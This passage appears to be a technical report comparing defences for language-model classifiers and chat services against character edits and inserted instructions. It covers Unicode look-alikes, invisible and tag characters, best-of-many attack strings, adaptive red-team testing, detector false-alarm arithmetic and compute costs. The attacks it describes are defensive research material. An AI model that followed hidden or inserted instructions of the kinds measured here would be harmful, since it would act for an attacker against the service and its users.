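| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Variation selectors after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Soft hyphens after 30% of characters | 41% |
| Zero-width spaces after 30% of characters | 37% |
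| Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters | 20% |
| Greek look-alikes for 30% of letters | 12% |
| Message hidden in tag characters | 3% |

The last row is reassuring only for classifiers like this one. A chat model may decode such a message and follow it.

The next table compares the defences by attack success rate. The filters ran in front of v1, so v1 is their baseline, while the control is the baseline for retraining.

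| Attack | v1 | Frozen filter | Informed filter | Control | Retrained on all four families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that the defences could use | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Held-out sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Held-out Unicode edits | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% | About 35% | About 32% |

The frozen filter removed about a third of the losses from held-out Unicode edits, and the informed filter removed nearly all of them. Both run in the same place and work the same way, so the difference comes from what their rules cover. A designer can get the better result without predicting every attack, because the Unicode Consortium's published lists identify invisible characters and NFKC already converts full-width letters.

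Retraining barely helped with the held-out Unicode edits. Khan and P report that it cut losses from character edits from 25% to 20%, but that figure averages the Unicode edits with held-out irrelevant text. Retraining reduced losses by 3.0 points on the Unicode edits and by 7.4 points on the irrelevant text. Even a model retrained only on character noise lost just 5.8 points less than the control on that kind of noise, and 3.7 points less on the held-out Unicode edits.

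These results probably understate what retraining can achieve. The model retrained on all four families had only about 190 rows with character noise, and no version had more than 761. Mady and colleagues got much better results from retraining against look-alike letters, but they used far more attacked text, and it contained the same kind of attack as the test. Neither study shows how well a large training set would protect against new kinds of character edit.

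Judging by Khan and P's group averages, v1's losses from held-out irrelevant text also rose unexpectedly, from 22% to about 36%, when the informed filter ran first. The Unicode rules change almost nothing in plain English filler, so the rules that delete whole sentences are the more likely cause. A service can avoid this risk by using only the character rules.

Combining retraining with the informed filter gave the lowest average across the four families of character edits and irrelevant text, at 9.1%, compared with 16.0% for retraining alone, 17.1% for the informed filter alone and 23.0% for v1.

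### Why retraining worked better on sentences

The inserted sentences all worked in much the same way, by naming the attacker's option. A command that named it succeeded on up to 45% of items against v1, while a command that named no option succeeded on 2% and an unrelated word on none. The model therefore only had to learn to ignore a sentence that names an option without giving a reason to choose it. The wording of the training attacks hardly mattered. A model retrained on direct commands resisted bare labels almost as well, and its losses to held-out sentences fell by 30 points.

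Even training on irrelevant text without instructions lowered the success rate of held-out sentences by about 16 points, presumably because the model learned to give less weight to text that didn't belong to the message.

Character edits have no such common feature. A soft hyphen, a Greek letter and a full-width letter each produce different tokens, and the model has to recover the original word from each. Learning to read one kind of edit doesn't teach it to read the others. It also can't ignore the edited words, because they contain the message.

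A filter, by contrast, handles variation selectors more easily than new phrasings, because one rule can delete every selector and restore the original text exactly. The frozen filter's list of phrases missed most of the new sentences because no such rule covers all the ways to phrase an instruction.

Khan and P predicted that training on one family would help little with the others. This was wrong for sentences but nearly right for characters. They wrote down 15 predictions before the experiments and added one during them. Of the 16, five held, five partly held and six failed.

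Two other studies suggest that a model's robustness to one kind of attack is a poor guide to its robustness to another. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested 30 set-ups of similar decision models on text and found that the set-ups that resisted perturbations didn't necessarily resist inserted instructions. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained a model against their Charmer attack, it became better at resisting character edits but not word substitutions. Training against word substitutions made the model more vulnerable to character edits.

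### Other comparisons of retraining and cleaning

Retraining did better against unfamiliar look-alikes in an older experiment. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced random characters with similar-looking ones in four language tasks. They trained models on one set of look-alikes and tested them on another. With half the characters replaced, retraining recovered 17 percentage points of the clean score on grouping words into phrases. But on predicting pronunciation, where every letter matters, it helped only when the test used look-alikes that the model might have been trained on.

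Researchers compared retraining on perturbed text with a rule that replaced each unusual character with the standard one whose image was most similar. The rule restored nearly normal performance when the only changes were added accents. Against more varied look-alikes, a model did better on most tasks if it both trained on perturbed text and represented characters by their images. No defence fully restored performance at the highest levels of damage, although people could still identify at least 93% of characters when 80% had been replaced. The models are long out of date, but the experiment shows how the two defences can complement each other. Rules work well for characters that they map correctly, and retraining gives some protection against the rest.

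Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, compared retraining with a combined approach for detecting AI-written text. Their program cleans a copy of each text, measures how much the copy differs from the original, and gives the classifier both the original text and these measurements. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each version detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

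| Attack | Retraining | Comparison with the cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 43.5% | 92.1% |
| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Keyboard typos | 70.0% | 94.8% |
| Swapped letters | 73.5% | 97.9% |
| Paraphrased text | 51.2% | 85.4% |

Retraining worked better against most character edits than against paraphrases, the opposite of Khan and P's ranking. The two studies used different sentence-level attacks. Khan and P inserted a sentence that a model could learn to ignore, whereas a paraphrase changes the whole text.

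There are three reasons to doubt the size of the advantage in the right-hand column. First, only a tenth of the 1,087 human texts were used for testing, so a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to about one text. Second, Sai Teja and colleagues describe a retraining set in which only the AI-written texts had been perturbed. If that also applied to the combined approach, the classifier could have learned that any sign of editing means AI authorship. It would then treat a harmless prompt with a few typos as just as suspicious as an attack. Third, all the attacks had also been used in training.

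*Baszta* (2026) tested cleaning in front of a Polish safety classifier, which is closer to how most services intend to use it. The classifier's training data already included look-alike characters, missing accents and letters replaced by digits. On 520 prompts, look-alikes changed 5.5% of its decisions without cleaning and none with it. The paper calls this test "a partly closed loop" because the cleaning program reverses edits that the developers themselves generated. The result confirms that the cleaning rules work as intended, but an attacker may use characters that the rules don't cover.

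Pruthi and colleagues' test is still the best direct comparison of defences against misspellings that use ordinary letters. In that test, spelling correction protected BERT far better than adversarial retraining did.

### Checking the model's answers

Khan and P's third defence leaves the text and the model unchanged and decides whether to trust the answer. The main version deletes every option name from the text, runs the model again and measures how far the probabilities shift. If a message gets the label "neutral" only because someone inserted a sentence containing that word, the shift will be large.

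They scored the check by AUROC, which Moffett and Dhingra called AUC and which here compares the suspicion scores of successful attacks with those of unaltered items. Suppose two attacks score 0.8 and 0.3, and three unaltered items score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The attack has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Khan and P compared this check with simpler warning signs, all on v1.

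| Warning sign | Held-out sentences and added options | Unicode edits and irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shifts when option names are deleted | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Answer shifts when one sentence is deleted | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Answer changes when the options are reordered | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Low probability for the chosen option | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The check that best detected inserted sentences did no better than chance on character edits. It works by deleting option names, so it can't undo an attack that only adds a soft hyphen. Checking for low confidence worked much better on character edits, probably because damaged text gives the model less evidence for any answer, whereas an inserted sentence gives it false evidence. When a new command succeeded against v1, the median probability of the wrong answer was 0.97, so a service that sends only low-confidence answers to a person would miss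 most of these attacks.

These checks score the model's answer, whereas a perplexity detector scores the input text, so the 0.46 doesn't predict how well such a detector would find the same edits.

Shill and Nandi do give a reason to clean text before scoring its probability. In their tests of AI-text detectors, Unicode edits broke the detectors that relied on token probabilities but barely affected trained classifiers. A perplexity detector also relies on token probabilities, so one option is to calculate perplexity on the cleaned text and have the filter report the characters it removed.

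### Thresholds that drift

A detector can raise far more false alarms on new traffic than on the data used to set its threshold. Khan and P set each threshold so that it flagged 5% of the unaltered items in four of their test sets. They then applied it to 220 other items, made up of job-related texts with 12 options that the model wasn't trained on and texts in languages other than English.

| Warning sign | False alarms on new items | Successful held-out attacks flagged |
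|---|---|---|
| Option names deleted | 8% | 67% |
| One sentence deleted | 14% | 20% |
| Low probability | 15% | 45% |
| Options reordered | 18% | 46% |

With 220 items, the margin of error is about four or five points, so the 8% could be partly due to chance, but the other three rates are clearly above 5%. The single-sentence check flagged hardly more attacks than harmless items, so it would be nearly useless here, although its AUROC of 0.71 looked respectable.

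Differences in task difficulty explain much of the drift. v1 answered 94% of unaltered items correctly in the sets used to choose the thresholds, 82% in the job-related texts and 73% in the other languages. A model tends to be less sure of its answers on a harder task, so a low-confidence alarm can be set off by difficult items as well as altered ones. The released version of Laya drifted less, with false positive rates between 4% and 15%, so the same procedure can give different results even for two versions of one model.

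Detectors of inserted instructions have the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.904 across runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold chosen for one training run would therefore be almost meaningless for another.

A simple word-based detector flagged 25% of harmless legal texts, while its detection rate stayed the same. Another detector had an F1 score above 0.98 in the usual test but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms. Training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated the errors on similar examples but left most of the errors on the public prompts.

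A perplexity detector is likely to drift for the same reasons. A service should recheck the false positive rate whenever it adds a language or a task. This check needs no attack prompts, because the rate depends only on harmless ones.

### Attackers who try many strings

An average success rate describes an attacker who picks one string and never learns whether it worked. To imitate a more determined attacker, Khan and P took 34 held-out attacks and kept the most successful one for each item. The 34 attacks were inserted sentences and changes to the options, and none relied on character edits alone. The table gives the success rate by the number of strings tried.

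| Defence | 1 string | 5 strings | 10 strings | All 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v1) | 23% | 54% | 65% | 87% |
| Frozen filter | 18% | 49% | 60% | 84% |
| Informed filter | 13% | 31% | 39% | 54% |
| Retraining on all four families | 5% | 15% | 26% | 58% |
| Retraining and informed filter | 3% | 10% | 15% | 35% |

The frozen filter lowers the attacker's success rate by about a fifth when the attacker has one string, and by only 3% when the attacker has all 34. Retraining keeps more of its benefit, but a model that resists 95% of single attempts still fails on more than half the items when the attacker can choose the string.

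If every string had the same independent 18% chance of success on every item, five strings would succeed on 63% of items and ten on 86%, compared with the 49% and 60% that Khan and P measured. Some items are evidently hard to attack with any of these strings, and similar strings tend to fail together. A defender therefore has to measure the effect of repeated attempts rather than calculate it from the average rate.

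The best of 34 is the most an attacker could achieve with those particular strings. Someone who writes new ones or uses a program to search for them might do better, and Khan and P ran no such search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and inserted instructions. Their attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

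An attacker could make a per-user limit on attempts less effective by practising on a public model and sending only the best strings to a service that had trained its own version. The attacks that worked best on the released version of Laya were mostly the same ones that worked best on v1 (a rank correlation of 0.95 over 45 attacks).

### An adaptive test for character edits

The figures in the last table don't apply directly to typos or look-alikes, but the table of character edits shows how much the choice of edit matters. v1 lost 35% of its right answers on average under held-out Unicode edits, and 71% under full-width letters. The frozen filter's published rules don't mention full-width letters, so the filter would probably do little to stop an attacker who switched to them.

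Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker means giving the tester full knowledge of it and asking what it fails to cover.

| Defence | Where the tester should look |
|---|---|
| Input filter | Misspellings in ordinary letters, characters missing from its lists, text that an exemption protects |
| Spelling repair | Typos that form another real word, names and technical terms |
| Perplexity detector | One or two edits in a long prompt, common misspellings |
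| Retrained model | Kinds of edit that were absent from its training data |

The tester then attacks the whole system, because one defence may block an edit that another misses, or make another defence less effective. For each item, the tester records how many attempts it takes to change the answer, up to a fixed limit. Plotting the attack's success rate at 1, 10 and 100 attempts shows how quickly the protection weakens as attempts increase. If the service returns only its final answer, the tester should also run the attack using only that answer as feedback.

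Each successful attack needs checking before it counts, because a search program may find an edit that makes the text unreadable or changes the right answer, which isn't a failure of the model. Lan and colleagues found that checking whether the original label still applied substantially reduced the attack success rates they measured. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the successful edits and answer the altered questions without seeing the originals.

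## Counting the costs and false alarms and choosing a combination

When harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags only 1% of harmless prompts can still be wrong in more than nine out of ten of its alarms. The best combination of defences therefore depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm a false alarm does, as well as on computing costs and upkeep.

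### False alarms among a million prompts

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, attackers have altered characters in 1,000 of them, and a detector flags 90% of those. The other 999,000 prompts are harmless. The table compares a false positive rate of 1% with one of 8.9%, the average for Jain and colleagues' windowed perplexity filter.

| | 1% false positives | 8.9% false positives |
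|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 88,911 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8.3% | 1.0% |

The last row is the detector's precision. If a is the share of prompts that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = d × a ÷ (d × a + f × (1 − a))

The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the other two.

| Attacks | 0.1% false positives | 1% false positives | 8.9% false positives |
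|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 prompts | 99% | 91% | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 48% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate must be about as low as the detection rate multiplied by the share of prompts that are attacks. With a 90% detection rate and one attack in 1,000 prompts, that is 0.09%. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. At a true rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 harmless prompts produces about ten false alarms, with a margin of error of about six.

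Services rarely know their attack rate precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does the same arithmetic for impersonation fraud, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. The rate can also change quickly. Microsoft's count of emails with tag characters rose about sixtyfold in a day.

The example treats careless typos as harmless. If 20% of prompts contain them and the detector flags 5% of those prompts, typos alone cause about 10,000 false alarms a day.

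### Real detectors and real traffic

A detection rate of 90% at a false positive rate of 1% is optimistic. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a small Meta model that detects inserted instructions, and found that it caught only 12.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1.03%. At those rates, PromptGuard would raise 128 true alarms and about 10,300 false ones in the example, a precision of 1.2%.

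A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. One detector of hijacked AI agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.88. When attacks made up 2% of traffic, it raised 12 false alarms for every true one at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its estimated precision was 0.4%. The mix of harmless inputs affected precision as much as the attack rate did. Neither study tested character edits, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare attack.

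If the harmless test data is too uniform, the measured false-alarm rate can be too low. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested a scanner that looks for suspicious text in product listings. It blocked none of 1,000 harmless shopping carts but 6 of 50 deliberately varied harmless texts (12%), mainly because its rules flagged Hebrew, program code and step-by-step tutorials. Even zero false alarms in 1,000 carts is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms a day in the example.

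The false-alarm rate can also be higher in use than in testing. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes that setting the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on the same harmless texts used for the test favours the detector, because a real service has to set it in advance. If the rate rises from 1% to 3% on new traffic, which is within the range of drift that Khan and P measured, precision in the example falls from 8.3% to 2.9%.

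The rate per prompt also understates how many people a detector affects. At 1% per prompt, a user who sends 20 harmless prompts has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. They usually aren't, because someone who writes in a language that the detector handles badly may trigger it constantly, while others never do.

### What a false alarm costs

The time spent on an alarm depends on how the service responds to it. The times in the next table are assumptions, except for the half second, which is about how long Llama Guard took per prompt in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's test.

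| Response to an alarm | Assumed cost of each | Daily cost at 1% false positives | Daily cost at 8.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the prompt | One lost answer | 9,990 answers | 88,911 answers |
| Ask the user to confirm or rephrase | 20 seconds of the user's time | 56 hours | 494 hours |
| Send the prompt to a reviewer | 30 seconds of staff time | 91 hours | 748 hours |
| Run another classifier | Half a second of processor time | 1.5 hours | 12.5 hours |

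The first two rows count only false alarms, but reviewers and classifiers must also handle true alarms. Reviewing every alarm would take 11 people working eight hours a day at the lower rate and 94 at the higher rate. Running an extra classifier is practical at either rate.

Blocking is the most harmful response for an honest user. Shire and Kim point out that a blocked prompt never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing the request.

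Blocking makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it causes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector blocks 11 harmless prompts for each attack it blocks, so the average attack must do at least 11 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked prompt. At 8.9%, it must do at least 99 times as much. If only one in five of the blocked attacks would have succeeded, these thresholds are five times as high for a successful attack.

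A service can improve precision by checking only the decisions where an attack would do serious harm. Suppose 10,000 of the million prompts are requests to move money, and these include 500 of the attacks. A detector used only on these requests raises 450 true alarms and 95 false ones, for a precision of 83%. It misses the 500 attacks elsewhere, so this approach is sensible only if those attacks matter much less. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives a similar example, in which more false alarms may be acceptable when the response is to call the customer back before a large transfer than when it is to block routine calls.

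A second check also improves precision. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 810 true and 500 false alarms remain at the lower rate, and precision rises from 8.3% to 62%. This assumes the two checks make independent errors. If both react to program code, precision would improve much less.

### Computing costs

A rough calculation shows how much computation each defence needs. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many operations as reading the text. These figures leave out some smaller amounts of computation, and the model sizes and token counts below are only illustrative.

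| Task | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Score a 500-token prompt with a 124-million-parameter model | 2 × 124 million × 500 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Read the same prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model | 2 × 8 billion × 500 | 8 × 10¹² |
| Fine-tune the larger model on 50 million tokens | 6 × 8 billion × 50 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fine-tune it with a search over 20 edits per example | (6 + 20 × 2) × 8 billion × 50 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

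Scoring a prompt with the small model takes 1.6% as much compute as reading it with the larger one. Fine-tuning takes as much compute as scoring roughly 19 million prompts, or about 19 days of traffic in the example. After that, a retrained model needs no more compute to run than the original, while a separate scoring model adds a little to every prompt.

The search multiplies training compute by about 7.7, because the larger model has to process all 20 candidates for each example before training on the worst one. Trying all 10,251 possible single edits of a 100-character text would multiply it by more than 3,400.

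On a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, fine-tuning would take about seven hours without the search and 51 hours with it. Scoring a day's million prompts would take 21 minutes. Real processors run small models less efficiently, so scoring would take longer in practice.

Character rules need far less computation than the small scoring model. If a filter performs 100 operations on each of the prompt's roughly 2,000 characters, it uses about two millionths as much.

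### Measured delays

Published measurements confirm that character rules are fast. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5% to the time a system took to retrieve documents and answer a question, and cleaning web formatting added 3.1%. *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that input cleaning took an average of 2.3 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, while a typical model takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to answer.

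Small models take longer than pattern matching but are still fast enough for a chat service. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) measured a median of 2.1 milliseconds for pattern matching and 18.4 milliseconds for a small classifier on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. A perplexity detector with a small scoring model might take about as long as the classifier, though none of these studies measured one.

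Checks that require a language model to generate text are much slower. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), a filter that rewrote its input consistently added more than 600 milliseconds. Repairing spelling with a language model would probably add a similar delay, which would grow with the length of the prompt.

Several model calls in a row can make a service too slow for conversation. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system that classifies entries in security logs. Adding language-model checks raised the share of attacks it caught from 25% to 94.5%, with one harmless entry blocked by mistake, but median time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The system could block an attack after one call, in about half a second, but entries that passed went through three calls, so harmless ones took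 the longest.

### Upkeep

The calculations above leave out most of the human work. Every change to a defence or to the model behind it requires a new test on clean and perturbed prompts. The provider of a hosted model may update it at short notice, so customers need a test set they can rerun quickly.

Testing can also use a lot of computation. A test that covers clean text and five kinds of perturbation, each at three strengths, with 1,000 tasks per condition, has 16,000 prompts. If the larger model reads 500 tokens and writes 200 for each prompt, the test takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 7% of the computation used for fine-tuning. Repeating the test in 12 languages takes almost as much computation as fine-tuning, and someone who reads each language must check that the perturbed tasks still make sense.

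Adversarial retraining has the highest upkeep because developers must repeat it for each new model. Bitton and colleagues cite the time and resources it takes as a reason to supplement it with a reusable normaliser. A service that replaces its model twice a year must repeat the training and the full test each time. Developers can reuse the perturbed examples, but they should first check that the new model still has the weakness.

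An input filter can stay in place when the main model changes. Maintaining it means adding new characters and emoji sequences, reviewing complaints and correcting exemptions. A perplexity detector can also keep its scoring model when the main model changes, but its threshold needs checking whenever the traffic changes.

### The order of the steps

Cleaning has to come before any check of what a prompt means. *Incorrect Behavior Order*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the reverse order as an error. A program that validates text before converting it to a standard form can miss data that becomes invalid after the conversion.

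But cleaning also removes the evidence of an attack, such as invisible characters that an attacker has put inside a word that a safety classifier should catch.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Classify, then clean | The classifier misses the broken word, and the main model receives it intact |
| Clean, then score perplexity and classify | The classifier can catch the word, but nothing shows that someone disguised it |
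| Clean and record the differences, then score and classify | The classifier can catch the word, and the service knows about the disguise |

A good order starts by storing the raw text. The filter then cleans a copy and records the number, kind and position of the characters it changed. Next, the perplexity detector scores the cleaned copy, using a threshold set on cleaned prompts, so a high score is more likely to come from misspellings or gibberish. If the service repairs spelling, it does so after this step, and only where the score or a dictionary suggests an error. The safety classifier runs last, on the exact text the main model will receive.

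The decision to block or review should combine the filter's record of changes, the perplexity score and the classifier's result. A suspicious record of changes still matters when the perplexity score is normal, because the detector scored the text after the filter had removed the suspicious characters.

Fast rules at the start can save time by stopping obvious attacks, but prompts that pass them should still go through the later checks. The log-classification study proposes running such a filter before its slow checks. The filter blocks an entry only if it finds a known sign of an attack, and it never marks an entry as safe.

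### The defences compared

| | Input filter | Perplexity detector | Adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | A few milliseconds or less per prompt | 1.6% of the main model's reading cost in the example | High for each new model, nothing extra per prompt |
| Works best against | Invisible characters, look-alikes and unusual encodings | Long strings of gibberish | Kinds of perturbation in the training data, including misspellings |
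| Main gap | Misspellings in ordinary letters | A few typos in a long prompt, fluent attacks | New kinds of character edit |
| False positives | Few with good exemptions, more in formulas and some scripts without them | Averages from 0% to 9% in published tests, often higher for code and rare languages | None for a chat model, but a retrained classifier needs a new threshold |
| Access to weights | Not needed | Not needed for the main model, but the detector needs token probabilities | Needed |
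| Upkeep | New characters and exemptions | New thresholds as traffic changes | New training for each model, new examples for each kind of attack |

The defences also differ in how much they lower clean accuracy. On Khan and P's 566 items, the two filters did not change it on average. Retraining on all four attack families lowered it by 1.9 points compared with the control, but this difference is within the margin of error. The items were short, synthetic texts, so they contained few of the formulas and code samples that filters tend to damage.

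### A hosted model without access to its weights

A company might answer customers' questions, mostly in English, with a rented model that it can't retrain and that may not provide token probabilities. Its best first choice is a cautious input filter that records every change.

The company should not correct ordinary typos at first, since strong models handle many of them. If typos lower accuracy by 4 points on a fifth of prompts, a spelling corrector that recovers half the loss raises overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, and wrong corrections on clean prompts can easily cancel that gain. Adding a corrector would be justified if typos caused a larger loss or if the corrector almost never changed clean prompts.

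A perplexity detector would require a separate scoring model, but it might be worth adding if attackers were sending long gibberish strings. If the model could issue refunds or reveal private data, the company would have a stronger reason to add a small classifier of its own that it could retrain. If tests found almost no loss from any perturbation and attackers had nothing to gain, even the filter would be optional.

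### A multilingual chat service

Suppose a company runs its own open model for users in a dozen languages, and its main problem is typing errors. The best combination is then an input filter with exemptions for scripts such as Persian, and adversarial retraining on realistic typos, with more examples for the languages in which typos reduce the model's accuracy most.

A single perplexity threshold would treat users of different languages unequally, because harmless multilingual prompts can have high perplexity, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues note. Suppose that 80% of prompts are in English, with a false positive rate of 1%, and the rest are in languages with a rate of 8%. The overall rate is only 2.4%, but two-thirds of the false alarms fall on the 20% of prompts in other languages. Separate thresholds for each language would help, but setting each one requires enough harmless prompts in that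 language.

Retraining also has to gain more overall on perturbed prompts than it loses on clean ones. If 20% of prompts contain typos, a 3-point gain on those adds 0.6 points overall, and a 0.75-point loss on the other 80% would cancel it. The company should do this calculation for each language, because an improvement in Hindi could hide a loss in Greek.

If a newer model already tolerates typos well, the company should switch to it and skip the retraining. Changing models often is also a reason to skip it, since each new model would have to be retrained. If the company can't check the training data in a language, it should use only clean examples in that language and test whether the retrained model still handles it as well as before.

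### A moderation classifier under steady attack

Screening social media posts for hate speech justifies the most defences, because the company owns its classifier and attackers can try many versions of a post and see at once whether each one appears. The company should use the input filter, retrain the classifier on both harmful and harmless perturbed posts, and add repair for misspellings that use ordinary letters. In Khan and P's tests, fewer character edits succeeded against a filter combined with retraining than against either alone.

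Retraining takes much less compute here because the classifier is small. Fine-tuning a model the size of Laya on 50 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, a nineteenth of the number for the 8-billion-parameter model. The company can therefore retrain often and may have enough compute to search for damaging edits. When a new trick appears, engineers can add a rule to the filter the same day and include the trick in the next round of training. Each round should include older attacks too, so that the classifier doesn't lose its resistance to them.

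Shire and Kim's results suggest that a classifier can handle perturbations well if it has trained on them. Their two fine-tuned detectors caught about 99% of inserted instructions disguised with look-alikes, invisible characters or digits in place of letters. Two general safety classifiers caught only 32% and 48%, but they also caught only 37% and 42% of undisguised instructions, so the disguises explain little of the gap between them and the fine-tuned detectors. The test used the same kinds of disguise as the training data, and the attackers didn't adapt to the detectors.

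When attacks are more common, a larger share of alarms are correct. If attackers have altered 5% of posts, and a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, 83% of its alarms are correct. In a million posts, it raises 54,500 alarms, which would take reviewers 454 hours at 30 seconds each. The company should therefore act automatically on clear cases and save reviewers for posts on which the classifier is unsure or gives different answers for the raw and cleaned text. Khan and P tested a mixed stream of clean and attacked items. When they withheld the fifth of inputs with the least confident answers, accuracy on the rest rose from 67.7% to 73.4%.

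Perplexity could help rank the posts waiting for review, but slang, names and deliberate misspellings make it a poor reason to remove a post. If attackers started paraphrasing instead of altering characters, the company should spend more on examples of harmful meaning and less on character rules. If the attack rate fell to one post in 1,000, precision would fall back to 8%, and the company should check flagged posts again instead of removing them automatically.
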